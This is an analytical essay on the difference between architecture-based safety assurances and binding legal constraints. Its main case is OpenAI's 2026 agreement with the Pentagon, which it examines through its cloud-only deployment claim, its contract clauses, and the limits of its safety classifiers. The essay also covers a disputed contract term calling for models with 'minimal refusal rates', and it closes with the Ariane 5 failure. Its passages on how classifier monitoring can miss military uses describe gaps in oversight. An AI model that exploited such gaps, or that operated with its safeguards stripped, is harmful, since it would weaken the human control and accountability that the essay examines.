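# Safety Claims Based on How a System Is Built, and Whether to Write Them into Binding Rules

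## What it means to say a system cannot do harm

In February 2026, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, agreed to supply AI models for the US military's classified networks. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the company said the deal would not let the military use the models to power autonomous weapons, and that it was "confident that this cannot happen." Part of its reasoning was technical. The models would run only in data centres, which users reach over a network (cloud deployment), and not on the device that acts, such as a drone (edge deployment).

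An architecture-based assurance is a claim that a system cannot cause a certain harm because of how its maker has currently built, configured or deployed it. A written constraint is a rule in a contract, policy, licence or law about what somebody may or may not do. People easily confuse the two, partly because English uses "cannot" for both.

### Four readings of "cannot"

In its strongest sense, "cannot" means that the laws of nature rule something out. Nothing can travel faster than light, for example, and no redesign of a spacecraft will change that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Varieties of Modality* (2012), an entry on the different ways in which things can be possible or necessary, also lists weaker senses. You cannot leave a palace whose doors are locked, but only until someone unlocks them. You cannot get from London to New York in under an hour because nobody has built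 a plane that fast, though a manufacturer might one day. And you cannot deduct your holidays from your taxes because the law forbids it, although nothing stops you from writing them on the form. The Oxford Advanced Learner's Dictionary's entry for *can* gives an everyday example of this last sense: "We can't wear jeans at work."

For a technical system, then, "it cannot do that" may mean that the act is

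- physically impossible,
- impossible for the system as built and configured today,
- possible only if the maker builds something new, or
- possible but not permitted.

A sentence can be true in one of these senses and false in another. In the encyclopedia entry, Caesar says he could have left the palace, since the doors were unlocked. Cleopatra answers that he couldn't have, since he had promised to meet her there, and both are right. A developer and a worried reader can misunderstand each other in the same way if the developer says a system cannot do harm, meaning that barriers in the system prevent it, and the reader takes this to mean that a law of nature rules it out.

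"Cannot" can also express a conclusion drawn from evidence, as in the dictionary's "That can't be Mary—she's in New York." Such a conclusion may be wrong even if nothing in the world changes. OpenAI's sentence partly uses "cannot" in this sense, since the company wrote that it was confident.

The philosophical distinction between general and specific abilities helps with the locked-door cases. *Abilities* (2010), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a trained tennis player who is miles from a court and has no racquet. She keeps the general ability to serve but lacks the specific ability, because she is in no position to serve now. The entry also describes the philosopher Kadri Vihvelin's division between narrow abilities, which depend only on internal make-up, and wide abilities, which also depend on surroundings. Exact duplicates have the same narrow abilities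 wherever they are.

The entry reserves the word "ability" for agents, so applying it to software is an analogy, but the analogy fits. Two copies of one AI model, one in a data centre and one on a drone, have identical parameters, the numbers that a developer sets by training and that determine what the model produces. An assurance based on where a model runs relies on the model lacking the means to do harm, not on any change to its training, much as a trained player can't play without a racquet.

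### What counts as architecture

Engineers use "architecture" broadly. SEBoK's *Architecture (glossary)*, part of an online guide to systems engineering, reproduces an international standard's definition of architecture as the "fundamental concepts or properties of a system in its environment", as embodied in its elements, their relationships and "the principles of its design and evolution". On this definition, architecture covers a system's relation to its environment and its change over time, as well as its code.

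An AI system's architecture includes where its software runs. It also includes the hardware, since a chip with too little memory cannot hold a large model, and the model's design and training. A developer may leave dangerous material out of the training data, or train the model to refuse certain requests. The last element is the safety stack, which consists of the classifiers (programs that sort requests and answers into acceptable and unacceptable), refusals and monitoring that a developer runs around its model.

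Some parts of a system are much easier to change than others. Replacing hardware or retraining a model takes money and time, but a classifier is only software, and its operator can replace it without touching the model. OpenAI counts "running and updating classifiers" among the strengths of its arrangement, which is reasonable, because people keep finding new ways to get around safeguards. But the operator can also make a classifier less strict. And if the model is open-weight, anyone can download its parameters and run it without the developer's safeguards.

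Architecture also works differently from law. In *The Law of the Horse*, an early essay on regulating the internet, the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig (1999) identified four kinds of constraint on behaviour: law, social norms, markets and architecture. Law and norms both threaten punishment after the act, by a government in the first case and a community in the second. Markets constrain through price. Architecture needs no threat. Lessig's example is that he cannot see through walls, which limits his ability to snoop whether or not snooping is illegal. Assurances based on architecture are attractive mainly because architecture also constrains people who would willingly break a rule.

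### Representation, warranty and covenant

Whether anyone can hold a developer to such an assurance depends on its legal form. Suppose an AI supplier writes, "The model runs only in our data centres." American contract law has traditionally recognised three forms for such a statement, namely representations, warranties and covenants. National Law Review's *Representations, Warranties and Covenants* (2009) distinguishes them mainly by the period they cover.

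The supplier's sentence, if left as it stands and made before or at signing, is a representation, which is a statement of past or existing fact that helps the other side decide whether to go ahead. JD Supra's *Representations Warranties and Covenants* gives the example of the certificate that comes with a violin. Representations never include future events, because a dealer can vouch for what the instrument is but cannot see the future. If the supplier's statement was false when made, the customer may in some circumstances undo the contract or recover damages for fraud. The customer has to show that they justifiably relied on the statement and that it was material, and the claim fails if the statement was substantially true. If the statement was true when made, there was no misrepresentation, even if the supplier moves the model onto a drone six months later.

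Suppose the contract now reads, "The supplier warrants that the model runs, and for the term of this contract will run, only in its data centres." This is a warranty, which guarantees that a fact is true and, if so worded, will stay true. IPWatchdog's *Contracts 101* (2018) distinguishes a warranty from a representation by the responsibility the speaker accepts. Someone who makes a representation should have investigated the statement and should believe it. Someone who gives a warranty accepts financial responsibility if the statement proves untrue, whether or not they investigated it. The customer need not show that it relied on the warranty, and the supplier must comply strictly. Moving the model to the drone is now a breach, for which the customer can recover the difference between the value promised and the value received, though the contract normally stays in force.

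"The supplier shall run the model only in its data centres" is a covenant, a promise about future conduct. It commits the supplier to keeping the system that way, rather than describing the system as it is. Sources differ on the remedy for breaking a covenant. IPWatchdog groups covenants with warranties and lists damages as the only remedy. National Law Review adds specific performance, a court order to do what one promised, and possibly termination if the covenant is important enough. The difference matters for a safety promise because paying the customer damages does not remove a model from a weapon.

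These categories are less rigid than they look. National Law Review notes that courts have become more willing to overlook the exact label, and a seller can give a warranty without meaning to. Under the sales law in Massachusetts General Court's *Section 2-313*, a seller's statement of fact about goods creates an express warranty once it "becomes part of the basis of the bargain". New York has the same rule, and Public.Law's *N.Y. Uniform Commercial Code Law Section 2-313* adds that the seller need not use the word "warrant" or "guarantee", but that mere opinion or commendation does not count. A customer who bought because of a statement on a company's website might therefore have a claim. But the rule covers goods, and access to an AI model in someone else's data centre looks more like a service. A court might also treat "we are confident that" as opinion. Mallesons' *What is the difference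 between a warranty and a representation?* (2026) explains that what technology buyers can do about a false sales statement depends in part on whether it became a term of the contract.

All of this protects the customer. Doneson observes in *A Promise is Not Always a Promise* that representations and warranties are most useful when one party relies on information that the other can get far more easily. The public depends on an AI developer's knowledge of its system at least as heavily as customers do, but usually has no contract with the developer.

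### What makes a constraint binding

A constraint is binding if the party it applies to cannot change it alone and someone else can enforce it. A rule that outsiders can enforce protects them very little if the company can rewrite it at will. The table ranks five common forms of constraint by how strongly they bind a developer, weakest first.

| Form | Who can change it | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
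| Blog post | The company alone | Generally nobody, as a promise about the future |
| Company policy | The company alone | The company, against its own staff |
| Contract | The parties, by agreement | Each party against the other |
| Condition of a government licence | The authority that issued the licence | That authority, for instance by withdrawing the licence |
| Statute | The legislature | Regulators, prosecutors and courts |

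The first two fail the test. Laws against fraud and deceptive advertising may cover a blog post that was false when it appeared, but they do not require a company to keep to its plans. *Lawrence Lessig on the increasing regulation of cyberspace* gives an example of how little a company's own promise secures. The music program RealJukebox secretly examined users' hard disks and sent what it found to its maker, RealNetworks. After this was discovered, the company first defended the practice and then promised to stop, but it could withdraw that promise. Lessig preferred a law, which RealNetworks could not repeal, that would make such data the property of the individual, so that taking them without permission would be theft.

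A contract passes the test, but only between its parties. They can agree to loosen it at any time, and outsiders may be unable to check its terms or find out that they have changed. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that when journalists sued for the Pentagon's contracts with AI companies, neither OpenAI nor the Pentagon supplied the full agreement. In the February update on classified networks, all the text under the heading on testing and refining models was blacked out.

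"Licence" can also mean a software licence, which belongs lower in the ranking because the developer grants the permission and the user must obey the conditions, so the document hardly constrains the developer. The ranking does not measure strictness. A company policy may forbid far more than any statute does, but it ranks lower because it is easier to withdraw.

### Possible, impossible, permitted, forbidden

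Whether a system can do a harm is a separate question from whether anyone is allowed to use it to do that harm. The two questions give four possible situations, and what protects the public differs in each.

| | Forbidden by a binding rule | Permitted |
|---|---|---|
| **Impossible today** | The architecture and the rule. If the technical barrier goes, the rule remains. | The architecture alone. Whoever removes the barrier breaks no rule. |
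| **Possible today** | The rule alone, through the threat of punishment and whatever enforcement stands behind it. | Neither. What remains is social norms, market pressure and the restraint of the people involved. |

An act may be "impossible today" because something blocks it, as a locked door blocks entry, or because nobody has yet built what it requires, such as a plane. If the laws of physics make an act impossible, prohibiting it adds nothing.

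An engineer can move a case from the top row to the bottom, by making the system able to do the harm, without consulting a lawyer. If a binding rule already forbids the harm, the public loses one of two protections. If no rule does, the public loses its only protection, and there may be no public sign of the change. Codifying an architecture-based assurance means writing it into a binding rule, which moves the case to the left-hand column but has drawbacks that make the step controversial.

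### How a true claim decays

A true assurance decays into a misleading one when the system or its surroundings change and people keep relying on it. A decayed assurance differs from a lie because it was true when made. It does not necessarily break a promise either, since the speaker may never have promised anything about the future.

The belief that governments could not regulate the internet could become false without any change to the protocols it was based on. The belief had a sound technical basis, because those protocols moved data without recording who had sent them or what they contained, and a government that cannot tell who did what has trouble enforcing a law. Many people concluded that freedom online was secure by nature. Lessig called this faith in "freedom guaranteed by the code" dangerous, "for the code is not fixed." Companies were already building systems to identify users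 and rate content, and they could add these on top of the original protocols.

English law has long dealt with a smaller version of the problem. In January 1934, Dr O'Flanagan truthfully told With, a prospective buyer of his medical practice, that it took in £2,000 a year, or about £38 a week. He then fell ill, and by the time they signed the contract in May, takings were down to £5 a week. He had not told With. In *With v O'Flanagan*, the Court of Appeal let With undo the purchase. Lord Wright held that a statement made to induce a contract is "a continuing representation", which the speaker must correct if it becomes untrue during the negotiations.

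The UK Supreme Court took up the same idea in a 2014 dispute over the lease of a grouse moor. Clifford Chance's *Contentious Commentary* (2014) reports that the owner carelessly misstated the number of birds to a man who later formed a partnership to take the lease. The partnership did not exist when the owner spoke, but the court pointed out that such representations continue in effect until the parties conclude the contract. Whether a particular statement does so depends on the facts of the case, according to New Law Journal's *Contract* (2014).

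The duty to correct therefore protects a buyer only until the contract is signed. If Dr O'Flanagan had fallen ill a week after signing, his statement about the takings would not have given the buyer, With, grounds to undo the sale.

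## A claim about where the model runs: OpenAI and the Pentagon

OpenAI made its claim about cloud deployment at the end of a public dispute between its rival Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Anthropic had refused the Pentagon's terms. Hours later, OpenAI accepted the main one but argued that its limits on military use would still hold, largely because of how it would run the models.

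### The dispute over "all lawful purposes"

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI for prototype AI tools, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. Early in 2026 it wanted to extend the work to classified networks and insisted that the companies allow "all lawful purposes". The condition mattered for classified work but hardly for unclassified work, where people would mostly use the models to make PowerPoint slides a bit faster, according to a source in Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). Relations were already tense after US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. The Wall Street Journal reported that they had used Claude in the raid, according to Scientific American.

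Anthropic wanted two exceptions, for mass domestic surveillance and for fully autonomous weapons. On 24 February Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, until 5:01 p.m. on Friday 27 February to drop them. Amodei refused. He objected to the weapons on practical grounds, saying that "frontier AI systems are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", and offered to help the Pentagon make them more reliable. The Decoder's *Inside the Anthropic-Pentagon breakdown*, drawing on reporting by The New York Times and The Atlantic, suggests that the talks failed over surveillance, because the Pentagon wanted to analyse commercial data about Americans in bulk. At 5:14 p.m. that Friday, Hegseth declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label the government had never before put on an American firm. Anthropic later challenged it in court.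 The two sides may have been closer than this suggests, since Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, emailed Anthropic on 4 March that "we are very close here", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had phoned Michael on 25 February. According to *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon* (Goldman, 2026), Altman told staff that Friday afternoon that OpenAI would build its own safety stack, decide which models to deploy and where, and keep them in the cloud and off "edge systems", a category that can include aircraft and drones. He announced the agreement that night, and the company published its explanation the next day.

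Critics focused on surveillance, and on 2 March OpenAI announced additional wording. The new text bars intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through purchased personal data. OpenAI also said the Pentagon had assured it that Pentagon intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service without a new agreement. The parties had not yet signed the new wording when Axios reported it. Altman conceded that the rushed announcement of the deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy". The published additions did not change the clause on autonomous weapons.

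### OpenAI's argument

In the question-and-answer part of its statement, OpenAI wrote that the cloud deployment "would not permit powering fully autonomous weapons, as this would require edge deployment." Laid out in steps, the argument is:

1. A fully autonomous weapon needs its AI model on board.
2. OpenAI supplies its models to the Pentagon only through the cloud.
3. So the Pentagon cannot use those models to power fully autonomous weapons.

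OpenAI based its promise about weapons on running the model in the cloud, along with its safety stack, the contract, existing law and the presence of its own staff. It cited all of these except the cloud when it promised that the deal would not lead to mass surveillance. Running the model in the cloud is therefore the only support specific to the weapons promise, and the one that would make the weapons use impossible rather than just prohibited.

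Katrina Mulligan, who leads OpenAI's national security partnerships, defended this approach in general terms, saying that selling a model with technical controls is "often more reliable than contract clauses" (Gizmodo, *OpenAI Leadership Defends Deal With Pentagon as Employees Wait in Limbo*). The argument has some merit, because a clause works only if the customer obeys it or someone enforces it, whereas a drone cannot run a model that nobody has put on it. OpenAI's claim then depends on whether the two premises are true and on what "power" means.

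### Whether an autonomous weapon needs the model on board

The best defence of this premise comes from outside OpenAI, in Schneider's interview with Michael Horowitz, *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*. Horowitz is a University of Pennsylvania professor who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote DoD Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomy in weapons. He uses the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon system, which is one that, after activation, can select and engage targets without human intervention. Warships have carried one such weapon since the 1980s, a gun called the Phalanx that an operator can set to shoot down incoming missiles by itself.

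Horowitz argues that a weapon operating without continuous human oversight will generally have no data link, and so no access to the cloud. A system that works only through the cloud therefore "almost by definition can't be used to power an autonomous weapon system". In Ukraine, for example, Russian jamming kept cutting the links between Ukrainian pilots and their drones, so some Ukrainian weapons can now fly the last kilometre and hit a target without a link, and therefore without access to a model in a distant data centre.

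This is a good argument about jammed drones, but it doesn't follow from the definition, which concerns human intervention, not where the computing happens. If a weapon sends its camera images to a data centre, and a model there picks the target and orders the strike, no human has intervened, and the weapon is autonomous by the Pentagon's test. Jamming makes such a weapon unreliable in some places. It matters less for a gun on a ship, or for a drone that trails a fibre-optic cable, which Ukrainian engineers have tried as a way round jamming. Horowitz himself says the distinction holds "based on where the technology is right now." So the premise describes a limit of current technology, and will stop being true if somebody overcomes that limit.

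Anthropic had considered and rejected the same solution during its own negotiations. According to The Atlantic, in a passage quoted in Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*, it reasoned that the line between cloud and edge is "less a wall and more of a gradient." Drones can join mesh networks, in which devices relay data for one another, and these can include cloud data centres. Armed forces will want to keep the connection as strong as they can, because access to a powerful model makes a drone more intelligent. The Decoder adds that a Pentagon programme, the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, is working to move computing closer to the fighting. In Anthropic's view, it makes no ethical difference whether a model that makes battlefield decisions runs in Virginia or in the war zone.

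The gradient between cloud and edge also makes OpenAI's term "cloud-only" less definite. OpenAI's statement doesn't define cloud or edge, except to describe edge devices as ones where use in lethal autonomous weapons would be possible. If the Pentagon put a rack of servers in a vehicle a few miles behind the front and drones reached it over a network, both sides could honestly describe the deployment as cloud-only.

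There is another reason, unrelated to the cloud, to think that OpenAI's models won't be flying drones soon. Horowitz agrees with Amodei that large language models aren't ready for this job and doubts that they would pass the Pentagon's own weapons review. As he understands it, the Pentagon wasn't asking for them either. If he is right, the harm is unlikely for now wherever the models run, but that protection weakens as the models improve.

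### What a model can do before the strike

Even if the final decision to fire always happens on the weapon, a cloud model could still do most of the work that leads up to it. A source familiar with the negotiations told The Verge, in a report that Transformer quotes, that OpenAI's technology "could very well be powering everything leading up to that point", with no guarantee that a human oversees the last step. Many drones already split their processing this way. A small vision model on a cheap onboard computer judges in a split second whether an object is a target, and the rest of the processing takes place in the cloud.

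Horowitz accepts that a cloud-based model could plan and direct military operations. He worries more about that use than about rogue drones, because senior commanders may trust a machine's recommendations more than its reliability warrants. He disagrees with Anthropic mainly about which systems should be called "autonomous weapons".

OpenAI's published red line is that nobody may use its technology to "direct" autonomous weapons systems, so its scope depends largely on what "direct" means. Sarah Shoker, who led OpenAI's geopolitics team for about three years, discusses the word in *A Few Observations on AI Companies and Their Military Usage Policies*. She expects OpenAI would accept its models being part of an autonomous weapons system and would look for a permissible role within it. In her view, the firing mechanism is a poor place to draw the line, since "the least AIish component of the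 AI weapons system is the trigger."

The cloud limit keeps OpenAI's most capable models off a drone that has lost its connection. This is a real constraint, but a narrower one than most readers would infer from a promise that the models cannot power autonomous weapons. A model that compiles the list of targets and assigns a drone to each has not "powered" the weapon in OpenAI's sense, even though it has made most of the decisions that determine who dies.

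### Models that the cloud limit does not cover

The premise that OpenAI supplies its models only through the cloud may be true of the models covered by this agreement, but it is not true of the open-weight models the company also releases. Neither the cloud limit nor OpenAI's safety stack applies to those models.

The gap had already come up in practice. Two weeks before the agreement, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) reported that OpenAI had partnered with two defence companies competing to build voice-controlled drone swarms for the Pentagon. People familiar with the project said that OpenAI's technology would only turn a commander's spoken orders into digital instructions, and would not operate the swarm, control weapons or choose targets. According to Shoker, an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the trial's use of OpenAI's open models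 would have to comply with the company's usage policy.

On the reported facts, this is a modest role, and several defence officials wanted to keep it that way. They told Bloomberg that generative AI should translate commands, not control how the drones behave, according to The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms*. Anthropic also sought a role in the $100 million contest, submitting a proposal while it was arguing with the Pentagon about its red lines, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026).

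But a decision about the trial's design, backed by a usage policy, confined OpenAI's models to translation, and where the models ran played no part. Shoker notes that one can read the policy in several ways, depending on whether a voice interface inside a weapons system counts as helping to build a weapon. An open-weight model can run on board a drone if it is small enough for the hardware, which is improving. In August 2026 The New York Times described fully autonomous drones running machine-learning software on Nvidia chips. The Intercept mentions this report but does not link the drones to OpenAI.

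Strictly speaking, none of this makes OpenAI's statement false. OpenAI said "cannot happen" in answer to whether "this deal" would enable the Pentagon to power autonomous weapons with OpenAI's models. The red line on the same page covers all "OpenAI technology", but the cloud argument supports only the narrower promise about the deal.

### What the published clauses forbid

The contract might close any gaps the architecture leaves. OpenAI published a few paragraphs of it. They first allow the Pentagon to use the system "for all lawful purposes", consistent with applicable law, operational requirements and established safety protocols. They then prohibit using it to "independently direct autonomous weapons", but only where a law, a regulation or the department's own policy calls for human control.

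The second half of that sentence greatly narrows the first, because the clause forbids nothing where no rule requires human control. The main Pentagon policy on the subject, Directive 3000.09, does not clearly require it. The directive governs how the department develops and fields autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, but bans neither. It requires that they allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase whose meaning is open to argument. Horowitz points out that other rules, rooted in the laws of war, require a human to be responsible and accountable for any use of force. On his account, though, a commander who knowingly activates a weapon that then finds its own targets can satisfy those rules. The clause may therefore permit the kind of weapon that OpenAI's readers thought it excluded.

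The Pentagon also writes many of the rules on which the clause depends. In a comment reproduced in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026), Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI said that the department has to follow the law and its own policy, but can change that policy whenever it likes. To the extent that the weapons clause depends on department policy, then, it hardly binds the Pentagon. Lawfare similarly concludes that setting limits by reference to outside rules effectively leaves the Pentagon to interpret them.

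According to Zvi's *A Tale of Three Contracts*, Anthropic's earlier contract expressly prohibited autonomous weapons without a human in the kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. Anthropic also ran monitoring classifiers and had engineers on site. OpenAI had presented its layers of technical protection as an improvement on companies that relied mainly on usage policies. If this account is right, Anthropic had comparable layers and a stronger clause on autonomous weapons.

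The published clauses also contain no cloud-only limit. On OpenAI's page, the deployment architecture and the contract are separate items in a list of what the agreement includes, and the limit appears under architecture, in OpenAI's own words. Yet in its answer to Anthropic, OpenAI referred to the cloud deployment surface "covered in our contract". That phrase could mean at least three things:

- An unpublished clause forbids deployment outside the cloud. This would be a covenant.
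- The contract covers a cloud service and nothing else. OpenAI would then have no duty to supply models for drones, but no duty to withhold them either, and the parties could sign a further contract for that.
- The contract merely describes how OpenAI delivers the service at present.

Only the first would forbid the change that matters. The amendment of 2 March shows that the parties could write explicit terms within days when they wanted to, and OpenAI promptly published them. OpenAI has published no comparable wording about the cloud. When a member of the public pressed Mulligan for more of the contract, she replied, "I do not agree that I'm obligated to share contract language with you," as quoted in The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings*.

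### Whether the safety stack can fill the gap

OpenAI says it keeps full discretion over its safety stack, so it could in principle block uses that the contract allows. Tillipman (2026), a specialist in procurement law, argues that OpenAI's control over its cloud-only deployment and safety systems may in practice restrict the Pentagon more than the express terms Anthropic wanted. Tillipman has doubts about the arrangement, but her argument is the strongest support for Mulligan's preference for technical controls.

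Those doubts concern what happens when the two parts of the deal conflict. In a comment quoted in Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage*, Tillipman asks which part of the agreement would prevail if the safety stack stopped the Pentagon from doing something lawful. Neither party has released the text that would settle this. The Verge's source believed OpenAI's classifiers would not be allowed to stop an action the government had determined to be legal.

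A more basic limitation is that classifiers examine what goes into a model and what comes out, not what happens to the answers afterward. This limits how far they can help OpenAI "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines, as it wrote they would. If an officer asks the model to rank twenty vehicles by how likely they are to carry missiles, the request looks the same whether a human will study the ranking before anyone fires or software will pass it straight to a drone. The Verge's source also objected that classifiers could not confirm whether a human had reviewed a decision to attack. Classifiers might still detect plainly forbidden requests, and OpenAI's engineers on site might know more about how a unit uses the answers.

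### Whether the contract preserves today's rules

OpenAI anticipated the worry that the government might loosen its rules. The company wrote that the contract refers to the relevant laws and policies "as they exist today", so the Pentagon must keep to current standards even if those laws and policies change. Mulligan explained that OpenAI had used "applicable law" to mean "the law applicable at the time the contract is signed".

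Howard and Versweyveld argue, partly from precedent, that the published wording does not achieve this. In 1871 a railway gave a couple named Mottley free passes for life to settle an injury claim. Congress outlawed free passes in 1906, and in 1911 the Supreme Court refused to enforce the railway's promise. Howard and Versweyveld conclude that courts judge a contract by the law in force when it is performed, even if the law was different when the parties signed.

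The Mottley case is less helpful than they suggest, because the law in that case became stricter. The danger for OpenAI is that the rules become looser, for instance if the Pentagon deletes a requirement for human control. The Mottley decision does not prevent a supplier and a customer from agreeing on a standard stricter than the law will later demand, and sellers routinely forbid legal uses of their products. The important question is whether OpenAI and the Pentagon wrote a stricter standard of this kind into the contract.

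Howard and Versweyveld have the stronger argument on that question. They cite *United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996), in which banks had promised to comply with "all applicable statutes", and they read the Supreme Court as including statutes passed later. Lawyers who want to fix the law at a certain date do so explicitly with a freezing clause, and OpenAI's excerpts contain none. (Howard and Versweyveld doubt that courts would enforce one against the US government.) The best textual support for OpenAI's position is that the excerpts name the version of Directive 3000.09 dated 25 January 2023, but that date appears in a separate sentence about testing weapons before deployment. The restriction on directing autonomous weapons refers to "law, regulation, or Department policy" without a date.

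An unpublished part of the contract could still settle the matter in OpenAI's favour. Lawfare observes that the public cannot assess how the supposed freeze works without the full agreement. Mulligan's explanation is evidence of what OpenAI intended, but courts look first at what the parties wrote, and the Pentagon has not publicly confirmed that it shared that intention.

### Ending the contract as a remedy

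OpenAI said that if the government broke the terms, it could terminate the contract, "as with any contract". But US government contracts differ from others in that a supplier often has to keep working during a dispute. OpenAI's deal grew out of a prototype agreement. Such agreements are flexible, so the parties may have negotiated broader rights to terminate, but the published excerpts contain no termination clause.

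Even an unrestricted right to leave would have limited value. OpenAI would first have to discover a violation on classified networks, using classifiers that cannot detect whether a human approved a strike. It would then have to show that the Pentagon had broken a term that depends partly on Pentagon policy. Termination would stop future use but would not undo what had already happened. A threat to leave may influence the Pentagon if it comes to depend on the models, though the treatment of Anthropic suggests that a company that left might face serious consequences.

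### The contract papers

In September 2026 The Intercept reported on more than 400 pages of contract documents, obtained through a lawsuit under the Freedom of Information Act. An amendment dated 27 February, the day of OpenAI's agreement, provides for OpenAI engineers to work inside the military, including in "warfighting support settings" such as combatant commands, and to help government staff set up and use the system. This confirms part of OpenAI's account, that its people would be "in the loop", but the legible text gives them a supporting role. Any power for OpenAI staff to supervise or object would most likely be in a section headed "System Oversight", which the government blacked out entirely. The released papers for Google and xAI have no such section, so OpenAI may well have won something there that its competitors did not.

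The Intercept describes no readable clause that confines the models to the cloud, though one may be redacted. So the documents neither confirm nor refute OpenAI's "covered in our contract" claim.

The documents did start an argument about a different layer of protection, the model's own safeguards. A version of the contract labelled P00003 calls for "OpenAI Mission Models" designed for national security work with "minimal refusal rates", meaning they would seldom turn down a request. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that the phrase probably referred to a model with few safeguards or none. In February, OpenAI had written that it was not giving the Pentagon "guardrails off" models.

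It is disputed whether OpenAI ever agreed to this wording. A separate document, signed by both sides on 6 February, indicates that the company accepted version P00003 that day. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon first confirmed that the version with the phrase was the signed one. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told the reporters to disregard that confirmation. Some days after that, the lawyer said the document was not the final version and that the correct one would follow. A Pentagon spokesperson then said that no "active" contract with OpenAI contains the phrase, which does not rule out that an earlier one did.

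OpenAI's denial was broader. Its spokesperson, Nate Evans, said that the company "has never agreed to contract language requiring 'minimal refusal rates'" and that the executed contract contains no such language. He said the document appeared to be an earlier draft, which the Pentagon had proposed before OpenAI gave feedback, and that the department agreed to remove the language after OpenAI rejected it. This is plausible, because negotiators exchange drafts and agencies sometimes release the wrong file. Either party could easily prove it by publishing the final page, but neither had done so when The Intercept's article appeared. The amendment of 27 February cannot settle the question, because the government redacted the matching passage.

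Evans also told The Intercept, in a general statement about the agreement, that OpenAI builds its tools to support legitimate national security work, including vital cyber defence, while refusing uses that cross its public red lines. He said the signed agreement reflects these restrictions and rules out domestic mass surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions. He added that OpenAI would continue to work closely with the Pentagon so that the military deploys its tools responsibly and safely. Evans mentioned no exceptions to the ban on directing autonomous weapons, but the only clause on the subject that OpenAI has published applies only where some other rule requires human control. Either the signed agreement contains a stronger clause that the public has not seen, or his summary left out the qualification.

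### The cloud-only limit in late 2026

An August 2026 copy of OpenAI's page, from six months after the agreement, still contained the words "we deploy via cloud". Evans's statement in September, as The Intercept quoted it, dealt with the red lines and did not mention where the models run. The August page is evidence of what OpenAI was still telling the public. It is much weaker evidence of where the models were running by then, because OpenAI has no published duty to update the page if the deployment changes, and outsiders cannot inspect a classified network.

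## Assumptions lost when software is reused

Even engineers with full access to a system can rely on a claim that it cannot do something after that claim has stopped being true. This happens when they reuse a part from an older system without knowing what made it safe there. A rocket exploded for this reason in 1996, and reused software had caused overdoses in hospital patients a decade earlier.

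### Ariane 5 flight 501

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5, a European satellite launcher, veered off course about 30 seconds after takeoff and exploded. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to one number in software reused from Ariane 4.

The software ran in the inertial reference system, a unit that measures which way the rocket is pointing and how it is moving. The rocket's main computer uses these measurements to steer. Ariane 5 carried two identical units, one active and one backup, with practically the same design as on Ariane 4. Before launch, while the rocket stands still, the software aligns the unit by working out which way is down and which way is north. As part of this, it calculates a "horizontal bias", which indicates how precise the alignment is and depends on the horizontal velocity the unit senses.

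The software held the horizontal bias as a 64-bit floating-point number and then converted it to a 16-bit signed integer, which can't go above 32,767. Converting a larger number causes an error. The engineers had checked every operation that might cause this kind of error and found seven variables at risk. Because they wanted to use no more than 80% of the computer's capacity, they protected only four, leaving the horizontal bias and two others unprotected. They reasoned that these three were either physically limited or had a large margin of safety.

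The engineers were right that the bias could not overflow on Ariane 4, because of the path that rocket follows in its first 40 seconds. But the board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to check this, and concluded that the engineers had not fully understood what values the bias could take after lift-off. The source code contained no reference to a justification. The project partners had all agreed to the assumption, but there was so much documentation that it was "essentially obscured, though not deliberately, from any external review."

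Ariane 5 accelerates harder at the start than Ariane 4, and its horizontal velocity builds up five times as fast. The partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the requirements for the inertial unit, so nobody tested the unit against that trajectory.

The alignment software didn't need to be running. On earlier Arianes, it kept running for 50 seconds after the unit switched to flight mode so that, if the countdown stopped in its last few seconds, the launch team could restart it without repeating an alignment that took 45 minutes or more. They had used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need the feature, but the engineers kept it, presumably because they didn't want to change software that had worked well on Ariane 4.

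The bias went over the limit in the backup unit 36.7 seconds after the command to ignite the main engine. The backup then shut down its processor, as the specification required after any such error. About 0.05 seconds later the active unit, which ran the same software, failed for the same reason. It sent out a diagnostic pattern, which the main computer processed as flight data. The computer then swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go, to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees from its direction of travel, and at 39 seconds it began to break up, which triggered its self-destruct system. If the bias had stayed within range for about ten more seconds, the alignment function would have finished its 50 seconds and stopped.

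The backup was useless because the designers had planned for random hardware failures. A second copy protects against a broken part but not a design error, which is in both copies.

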